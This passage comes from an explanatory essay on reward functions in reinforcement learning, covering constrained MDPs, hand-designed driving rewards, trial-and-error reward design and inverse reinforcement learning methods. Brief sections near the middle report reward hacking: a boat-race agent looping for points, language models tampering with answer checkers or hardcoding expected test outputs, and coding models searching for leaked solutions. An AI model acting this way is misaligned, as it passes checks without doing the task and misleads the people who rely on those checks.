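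Constraints are a different, compact fix. The courier's limit adds only one more reward function, which counts accidents, and one threshold. A single reward with a penalty for each accident cannot replace the limit, because no penalty singles out the correct policy of using the fast road for half her trips. At 250 minutes per accident, the 2% risk exactly cancels the 5 minutes that the fast road saves, so using it for half her trips is optimal, but so is using it for all of them. With a smaller penalty she should always take the fast road, and with a larger one she should never take it.

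Szepesvári explains why this happens in general. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one may require the agent to randomise. The right probabilities can depend on how often the agent starts in each state. In his two-state example, the agent should move from the left state to the right one with probability 2/3 if 60% of runs start on the left, but with probability 1/3 if 75% do.

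The penalty also transfers badly, because it was correct for only one set of roads. In a city where the fast road saves 10 minutes at the same risk, a penalty of 250 minutes per accident makes the courier take that road on every trip, at twice the permitted risk. The original limit on risk still applies there unchanged.

Keeping constraints separate makes finding a policy computationally harder. A linear program can solve a constrained MDP if the policy may randomise, but Szepesvári notes that randomising is hard to defend in a product such as a self-driving car. If the policy must be deterministic, even checking whether one exists that meets the limits is NP-hard.

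A designer can also keep several separate rewards, such as safety, punctuality and energy use for a taxi. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues for this against Silver and colleagues, who held that a single number can already represent weighted combinations of objectives. That is true, since a fixed weighted sum is itself a single reward, so several rewards express more only when they are combined another way. One such rule ranks the rewards and uses a lower one only to break ties in those above it, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) works out axioms for it. The description then needs a function for each objective and a rule for combining them, but a designer whose priorities change can rewrite the rule without changing the functions.

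*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven ways of writing goals and rates eight of them as more expressive than a Markov reward. The single Markov reward has lasted mainly because it is convenient for dynamic programming, the step-by-step use of the Bellman equation on which many planning and learning algorithms rely.

### Reward as a training signal

The discussion so far treats a reward as a statement of what somebody wants. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects that much of reinforcement learning uses reward differently. He focuses mainly on policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network to make actions that led to reward more likely. The reward affects the network only through these adjustments, so a network can earn a lot of reward without aiming for it.

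Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising a can and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but training has not given it a habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but did not make them care chiefly about it.

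Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the reward-maximising policy. Turner objects that they assume far more exploration than is realistic, since a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He concludes that designers should treat reward as a schedule for shaping an agent, not as a measure of how good each state is. In practice, reward often serves as both. Abel and colleagues distinguish the reward that defines a task from the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it, and their results concern only the task-defining reward.

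In 2025 Turner qualified his argument, acknowledging that a language model may already be able to reason about reward before reinforcement learning begins, in which case training could strengthen that reasoning. Whether training does so is an empirical question.

The objection does not undermine the transfer claim where the reward specifies what an optimiser should maximise. The planner at the closed bridge calculates its route from the reward function and the map, so it maximises the reward by construction. Turner himself expects the amount of search an agent does while running to matter. Retraining in the new environment also works if it finds a good enough policy, because suboptimality depends on what the policy does there, not on what the agent is aiming for.

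But the objection does apply when someone trains a network in one environment and moves it to another without retraining. If the goal was the only red object during training, every reward for reaching the goal was also a reward for reaching something red. In a building with a blue goal and a red fire extinguisher, the network may then head for the extinguisher. The reward function still ranks the two outcomes correctly, but the network is no longer being trained on it.

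When the expert in IRL is itself a trained program, IRL may not recover the reward that the program's designer wrote. An observer who watched this network in the second building would instead infer a reward for red objects, which would be a fair description of what the network pursues.

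## What it costs to write a reward function by hand

Even when a reward function can describe a task, someone has to find that function. The designer has to decide how much each aim matters and choose a reward that an agent can learn from, then test it repeatedly and correct errors that appear only after training. Researchers have measured parts of this effort, mostly in driving and in small simulated worlds.

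### Weighing one aim against another

A reward function for driving has to combine travel time, safety, legality, comfort, fuel use, wear on the car and effects on other road users into one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) describes what this takes. The designer has to list the aims, find a measure for each and combine the measures. The right weights depend on whose interests count, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians want different things. Driving culture also varies by region, so one model of car might need several reward functions.

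Even progress towards the destination is hard to measure. If the measure is the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Other aims come in units that nobody knows how to convert. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison. A driver who brakes late but safely may frighten the passengers, and it is unclear what number should represent that.

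One way around the problem is to price everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. If a faster route saves $5 worth of time but adds a two-in-a-million risk of death, the risk costs $23.20 and the slower route is better. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving project that had measured its reward in money.

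Learning the reward from demonstrations would remove only some of this work. Knox and colleagues note that, traditionally, a person has still chosen the attributes and only the weights have been learned. Neural networks can avoid that choice, but there is still no apparent way to check a learned reward without already knowing the true one.

Setting the weights is hard even when somebody else has chosen the attributes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to adjust the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The participants watched pairs of video clips, learned which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and changed the weights until they were satisfied.

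Five of them saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip. They made 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test runs. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which for five people implies that one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The remaining six people also saw a score for how closely their reward's ranking of the clips matched the expert's. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs. With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

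### Sparse and dense rewards

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. With this sparse reward, the agent learns nothing until it first succeeds by chance. If success takes 20 correct two-way choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, such as a point for each correct choice, so the agent can learn the choices one at a time.

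An agent may be able to collect the intermediate rewards without doing the task. If a robot earns a point for every metre it moves towards a goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a well-known early case in 2016. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount, an agent in a boat-racing game looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race.

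Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. One version, potential shaping, provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but many designers add guidance without that guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and judged that 13 clearly used shaping and another 2 arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. Of the ten papers the reviewers studied most closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated the guidance from the true reward.

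Each of these habits is usually good driving but sometimes a mistake. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one of the papers, on a racing game, the researchers acknowledged that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Shaping also makes a reward less portable, because it builds part of a policy into the reward. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would work poorly in a city where parked vans often block a lane.

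### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues also devised eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function, several of them without training an agent. One check compares two trips that any sensible person would rank in the same order: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

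Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, and a parked car scores 0. The reviewers could do this calculation for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

Raising the penalty above 5 would correct this comparison, but the reward could still favour driving with far too many crashes. With a penalty of C points, a car that averages C kilometres between collisions scores zero, the same as a parked car. A penalty of 10 therefore makes driving score higher than parking for any car that averages more than 10 kilometres between collisions. If the public would accept a collision only every 500,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be 500,000 points.

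All nine published rewards set this threshold below the reviewers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the strictest, driving would still be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The human figures are rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

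Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained agent that crashes once a kilometre would lose almost 500,000 points per kilometre, and could quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer then has to write down the true value separately and treat the smaller one as a temporary teaching aid.

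Their remaining checks look for missing aims, double counting, trial-and-error design, incomplete descriptions and loopholes that a trained agent has found. Double counting is easy to do by accident. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the same dent twice. Only one of the ten papers gave its full reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so the reviewers had to get the missing details of the other nine from their authors. Anyone who wanted to reuse those rewards elsewhere would have had to do the same.

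### Trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They began with a weighted sum of attributes, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or the attributes until they liked the result. Engineers described much the same practice in 1965 as "cut-and-try".

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues examined how designing a reward function by trial and error affects the result. They first surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Seven had changed a reward because the agent had found a loophole in it, and 13 because the agent had stopped improving.

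The researchers suspected that this process overfits the reward, producing one that works well with the algorithm and settings used in the trials but poorly with others. They tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at each step unless it ate on the previous one, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

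A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the sparse reward, which counts the steps without hunger, and two rewards that experts later wrote for the same task.

| State | Sparse reward | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
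| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training. They then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for exact opposites. In three comparisons that changed the discount factor and one that changed the learning rate, τ was between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward function's rank under one setting was therefore almost useless for predicting its rank under another.

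The discount factor is a debatable test because it is part of the problem as well as a setting. The same reward can have different optimal policies at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, even if the agent learns perfectly. The learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates, does not affect which policy is optimal, and τ was only 0.11 in the learning-rate test.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The researchers tried 107 expert-written reward functions with each of four algorithms. Across the six pairs of algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward kept agents fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 steps with A2C. A rerun with 30 agents per algorithm narrowed this gap but didn't eliminate it. With 107 functions, most of these correlations are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so they are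 weaker evidence than the larger experiment. For one pair of algorithms, PPO and A2C, the same function was the best of the 107, the plain sparse reward.

### Thirty experts at work

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 one.

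Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, so it would have been enough. Yet 97% of the participants shaped their reward, and they tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, because in at least one arrangement of food and water its optimal policy did worse than that of the sparse reward. The share of correct submissions fell from 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners.

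Under Participant 23's reward, the distance between food and water can affect whether the agent goes to eat. Suppose, for simplicity, that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink and that drinking takes no time. If the food is 3 steps from the water, the agent walks there for 3 steps at 0.5, eats for 7 steps at 1, and walks back thirsty for 3 steps at −0.05. The trip earns 8.35 points in 13 steps, or 0.64 per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.5 per step, so the agent goes to eat.

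If the food is 9 steps away, the agent has time to eat only once before it has to walk back. It earns 5.05 points in 19 steps, or 0.27 per step, which is less than it would earn by staying at the water and never eating. The reward of 0.5 for not being thirsty was supposed to help the agent reach food, but at this distance it leads the agent to stay at the water. The sparse reward is correct in both layouts.

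This error came from a common way of thinking about rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Participant 25 did this and produced a reward whose optimal policy is to drink forever. An agent maximises total reward over time, so a mildly good state it can stay in indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one it can reach only occasionally. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

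The researchers also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that an earlier attempt beat their final choice by a wide margin when retrained with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20, for example, abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored about 1,000. But the participants were competing to submit the best combination of reward and algorithm, so they had no reason to want a reward that worked with other algorithms. The 68% figure shows that trial and error produces specialised rewards, but not that the participants did the assigned task badly. The 53% figure doesn't have this problem, because a reward with the wrong optimal policy is wrong for any algorithm that learns it fully.

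All of this evidence comes from one small game in which the true aim was known. Booth and colleagues point out that stating the aim is often difficult in itself. They recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the problem and once as an adjustable aid to learning. This would also help with transfer, because the designer could reuse the first version in a new environment and discard the second.

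### What a written reward is evidence of

Participant 23's reward contained good information about layouts with nearby food but was misleading about the others. Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, is a way to use the good information without trusting the rest. It treats the written reward as evidence and infers which true rewards could have led a reasonable designer to write it for the environments she had in mind.

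In their example, a designer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives into it.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

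P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · U)

where U is the true reward that the robot would collect, on average, by pursuing the written reward in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward.

The reward Alice wrote is evidence that she minds grass, since a reward that sent the robot round it would have been an odd choice if she didn't. But the training environment had no lava, so the robot would have behaved identically whether the true value of a lava square was −10, 0 or +10. The written value of 0 is therefore no evidence about lava, and all three candidates stay as likely as they were before.

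The robot still has to choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose the three values are equally likely, and a shortcut crosses two squares of lava while a detour loses 4 points for the extra time. A lava square is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the shortcut. The researchers' robot instead compares the worst cases, which are −20 for the shortcut and −4 for the detour, and takes the detour.

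In simulated grids with 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It could do so even without a lava detector, using only 50 measurements of each square. The method had more trouble when the reward depended on a classifier that labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot began reasoning about rewards.

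Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the caution that kept the traveller off the ferry would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold. Their method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it can't find the true reward unless something close to it is among the candidates.

The 2017 experiments used a simulated designer, and the method assumes that a designer's mistakes are random and that her reward mostly works where she tested it. In the later sessions with experts, however, many participants made the same systematic mistake, and 5 of the 30 wrote a reward that failed even in the easy layouts. A robot that assumed those five were competent could become confident of the wrong aim. Booth and colleagues still saw their results as support for treating a written reward only as evidence.

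Designers can try to avoid narrow rewards by testing in several environments, but this makes tuning harder because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then used inverse reward design to combine them. In tests with grid maps and a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the combined reward's suboptimality was 69.8% lower than that of the single reward.

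In the grid study, the 30 participants were copying the route of a robot whose true reward the researchers knew. They did not have to work out what they wanted, so the time saved was in tuning the reward, not in weighing goals. The advantage was also greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, such as a map with grass but no water.

### Errors that surface after training

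Some mistakes stay hidden until an agent has learned to exploit them, and may be hard to trace even then. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its language models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The habit built up gradually over several generations of models, whereas most faults show up as a sudden change in a test score, which points to a particular change in training.

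ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward that was meant to encourage good answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality but accidentally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward. This habit was harmless, but the company's engineers might have taken just as long to notice one that mattered more.

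*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a more serious habit by training language models in a controlled environment where they could get the reward by interfering with the program that checked their answers. One coding model's rate of cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. The tendency to exploit a check carried over to the new problems, but the models cheated in a different way, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. The training included a stage of imitating example solutions as well as reinforcement learning, so the flawed reward was not the only possible cause.

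### Where success is easy to check

Writing a reward function by hand is much easier when an easy-to-run test can tell whether the agent has succeeded. The rules of chess determine who has won, a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a set of tests shows whether a program gives the right outputs. In these cases, the designer doesn't have to weigh competing goals such as speed and comfort, and a sparse reward for success describes the task accurately. People who claim that rewards are hard to write for most problems tend to draw their examples from driving and robotics, where no such test exists.

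Sparse rewards can still be hard to learn from in these tasks, but designers can choose problems of the right difficulty instead of shaping the reward. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a model learns little from a coding task it always fails or always solves, but gets a useful signal from one it sometimes solves.

The check also has to cover everything that matters. The boat race game had an exact score, but scoring well was not the same as winning. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Tests are a stand-in for a program's correctness, and a model may find a way to pass them without writing a correct program.

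Gui gave current coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment with no network access and no copy of the solution. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, though seldom on the easier problems. Gui believes the models learned to do this in earlier training environments that had leaked answers. That would fit the results, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training. The behaviour may be getting less common. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

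For tested code, much of the work moves from writing the reward to securing the environment around it. This can still be worthwhile, because a company can fix a leak once for thousands of tasks and doesn't need an expert to demonstrate each solution. A driving team has no equivalent of the test suite, so it has to watch cars drive to find out what its reward is missing.

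## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

The best-known methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations make different assumptions about how skilled the expert is, and some of them produce a good policy without identifying a unique reward.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case. The learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state, and the expert never makes a mistake. The reward depends on the state alone. Ng and Russell wanted rewards under which no other action would beat the expert's. They proved, as The Gradient explains, that the expert's policy is optimal if and only if every other action a satisfies

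(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P* holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, Pₐ holds those for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value function of the expert's policy. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under a.

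The commuter from the first section has a choice only at the office, where she takes the bridge. With a 0.2 chance of a queue and γ = 0.9, the condition works out as

0.64 × home + 0.36 × queue ≥ ring road

where each name stands for the reward for one step in that state. Her real rewards (0 at home, −1 in the queue and −1 on the ring road) satisfy it. But so does a reward of zero everywhere. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the all-zero reward is always a solution and always a useless one, because it makes every policy optimal.

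Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The first is for a wide margin between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action, summed over all states. The second is for simple rewards, and it subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. This penalty tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The constraints and the objective are linear, or easy to rewrite in linear form, so a standard linear programming solver can solve the problem efficiently.

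For the commuter, with a cap of 1, the programme maximises 0.64 × home + 0.36 × queue − ring road, minus the penalty. A state gets a non-zero reward only if its coefficient is larger than λ.

| Penalty λ | Home | Queue | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.36 to 0.64 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.64 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her real rewards | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The inferred reward in every row is consistent with her taking the bridge, but none is correct. With a small penalty, the programme assigns queuing the same reward as being at home. With a larger one, the inferred reward implies only that she dislikes the ring road. If roadworks raise the chance of a queue to 0.8, the ring road becomes better for her, but a planner using any of the three non-zero rewards will still send her to the bridge.

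The margin and the penalty are reasonable ways to choose a single reward function, but they provide no evidence about what the commuter wants. Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. The designer also has to pick λ, and in this example λ alone determines what the commuter seems to want.

A learner seldom knows what the expert would do in every state, but Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories of the expert's behaviour. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, compares the estimated value of the expert's policy with the values of a set of other policies, and picks weights that favour the expert's. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats the comparison.

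### Matching the expert's feature totals

Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed this loop into a method with a performance guarantee in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner receives demonstrations, the dynamics and a list of features, such as "in the right lane" or "colliding with another car". The method assumes the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w.

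For any policy, the learner can compute the expected discounted total of each feature over time. These totals are the policy's feature expectations, μ. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's value is w · μ.

Suppose an expert's totals are 6 for the right lane and 4 for the middle lane. The expert's value is 6 if the true weights are 1 and 0, and 4.4 if they are 0.2 and 0.8. A learner with the same totals gets the same value as the expert in both cases, without knowing which weights are right.

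The algorithm looks for such a learner in four steps.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

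When the loop stops, the collection contains, for any possible weights, at least one policy that does as well as the expert to within ε. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's. Random choice gives a mixture of policies that are optimal for different weights, so no single set of weights corresponds to it.

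Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, and a probability of at least 1 − δ of success, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

This formula does not include the number of states, so a larger world does not in itself require more demonstrations. However, the bound is very conservative. For 15 features, a 95% chance of success and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, it gives about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute demonstration for each driving style in their simulation, which also had 15 features.

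"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an experiment with five driving styles demonstrated in a simulator, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies visibly copied all five. The nice driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane, as did the policy learned from it. The nasty driver was in collision 12% of the time, and the policy learned from it 13%.

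The inferred weights reflect the driver's preferences less accurately than the resulting behaviour does. The nice driver's stated order of preference was the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane, and then off the road on either side. The weights behind the chosen policy were almost identical for the middle and left lanes (0.0078 and 0.0077), and they penalised driving off the left side about twelve times as heavily as driving off the right. The driver had used the right verge to avoid other cars but never the left one, which may explain the difference. Abbeel and Ng thought that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but said that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

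The guarantee depends only on matching the expert's feature totals, so the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, as they acknowledged. If parked cars later block the right verge, the old totals may be out of reach, and a planner has to decide whether using the left verge, using another lane or colliding is the least bad alternative. That decision depends on the reward's weights, which the method did not need to infer correctly to match the totals.

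### Maximum entropy

Real drivers take wrong turns, and different drivers choose different routes for the same trip, so there may be no useful reward that makes all the demonstrations optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that Abbeel and Ng's method then has to mix several policies to match the feature totals, and that many different mixtures match them.

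Ziebart and colleagues keep the requirement to match the totals but choose among the possibilities by the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature totals, the method takes the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths for reasons the data don't support. When the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution is

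P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths. This describes an entropy-regularised expert, who favours better paths but takes every path with some probability. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path with a reward 1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner then picks the weights under which the formula gives the observed paths the highest probability. It can find these weights step by step, each time adjusting them in the direction given by the expert's average feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. The search ends when the two sets of totals match, so the result also has Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee. With deterministic dynamics the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

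For example, suppose commuters can reach a town by a 2-step road or a 4-step road, and 73% take the shorter one. The only feature is the number of steps, so the only unknown is the reward per step. Under the model, the log odds of choosing one road over the other equal the difference in their total rewards. The observed log odds of choosing the shorter road are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The longer road has two more steps, so the reward per step is about −0.5.

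The next table compares this with two other possible costs. The last column is the average log-likelihood of one commuter's choice.

| Cost of a step | Predicted share on 2-step road | Predicted average steps | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.00 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.54 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.24 | −0.67 |

The real commuters average 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 4 = 2.54 steps. A cost of 0.5 matches that average and also gives the highest likelihood.

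Now a 3-step road opens. The 2-, 3- and 4-step roads have total rewards of −1, −1.5 and −2, with exponentials of 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives predicted shares of about 51%, 31% and 19% (the total is 101% because of rounding). A clone of the commuters would only reproduce the 73% to 27% split between the original two roads, which gives no prediction for a road that nobody has used.

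The prediction assumes that only the number of steps matters. It also keeps the ratio of traffic on the two old roads at about 2.7 to 1, whatever other roads open. But if the new road shares most of its length with the 2-step road, commuters may see the two as versions of one route, and the new road would then take most of its traffic from the 2-step road.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and kinds of turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% when the prediction was always the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. All the tests used the same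 roads as the training data, so they show that the weights carry over to new trips in the same city.

### When the environment is random

The path formula can mispredict behavior when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a safe road always takes 3 steps, and a risky road takes 1 or 5 with equal probability. Both average 3 steps, so commuters who care only about the average should split evenly. Ziebart and colleagues handled randomness with an approximation that multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of its random outcomes. At a cost of 0.5 a step, this gives the safe road a weight of 0.22 and the risky road a weight of 0.34, so the model predicts that 61% of commuters will take the risky road. This happens because the exponential raises the weight of a 1-step trip more than it lowers the weight of a 5-step trip. An observer who used this model and saw an even split would have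 to conclude that commuters also dislike the risky road itself.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version by Ziebart, corrects this error. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, given what the expert knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The probability of an action becomes

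π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value V of the next state, averaged over the dynamics. The sum runs over all the actions. This is close to the Bellman equation, but a smoothed maximum replaces the strict one. In the example, both roads have a Q of −1.5, so the model predicts an even split.

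The likelihood of a demonstration is now the product of these probabilities for each action the expert took. The learner can maximise this likelihood even when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, so a neural network can represent the reward. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called this the most popular formulation of IRL. It always produces a specific reward function, which a planner can try in another environment.

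Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with linear features, the squared error in the inferred weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves the error. Unlike earlier results, theirs does not require the expert to visit every part of the state space often enough. However, their measure of error ignores changes in the weights that would not alter behaviour in the training environment. More demonstrations from one city may therefore do nothing to correct a weight that matters only in another.

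### GAIL copies the expert without leaving a reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse IRL as a two-player game. One player picks the reward that most favours the expert over the best alternative policy, and the other picks the policy that does best under that reward. With unlimited data, this game has the same solution as maximising the likelihood. The game is also the basis of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

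GAIL trains two neural networks together, a policy that acts in the environment and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator rates its actions as more likely to be the expert's. As the policy improves, the discriminator trains on the policy's latest behaviour to detect any remaining differences from the expert's.

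Unlike behaviour cloning, this requires training the policy in the environment or a simulator, but the policy learns to recover from its own mistakes. A cloned policy is trained only on states the expert visited, so one error can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make another.

The discriminator's output serves as a reward during training, but it measures how the expert's driving differs from the policy's, not what either driver wants. Suppose an expert takes the bridge on 90% of trips and the ring road on 10%, while the untrained policy takes each on half. An ideal discriminator scores the bridge at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and the ring road at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. Training on these scores makes the policy take the bridge more often. Once it also takes the bridge on 90% of trips, both scores are exactly 0.5.

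Once the policy perfectly matches the demonstrations, the reward is the same for both roads, so a planner that maximised it would have no basis for choosing between them. If the bridge then closed, the designer would have a policy that usually drives to the bridge and a discriminator whose scores give no useful information about the detour. In practice, training stops a little before a perfect match, but the scores then mostly reflect the small differences that happen to remain. Adversarial IRL, a later method, restructures the discriminator so that a usable reward can be recovered after training.

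### Route choice in Google Maps

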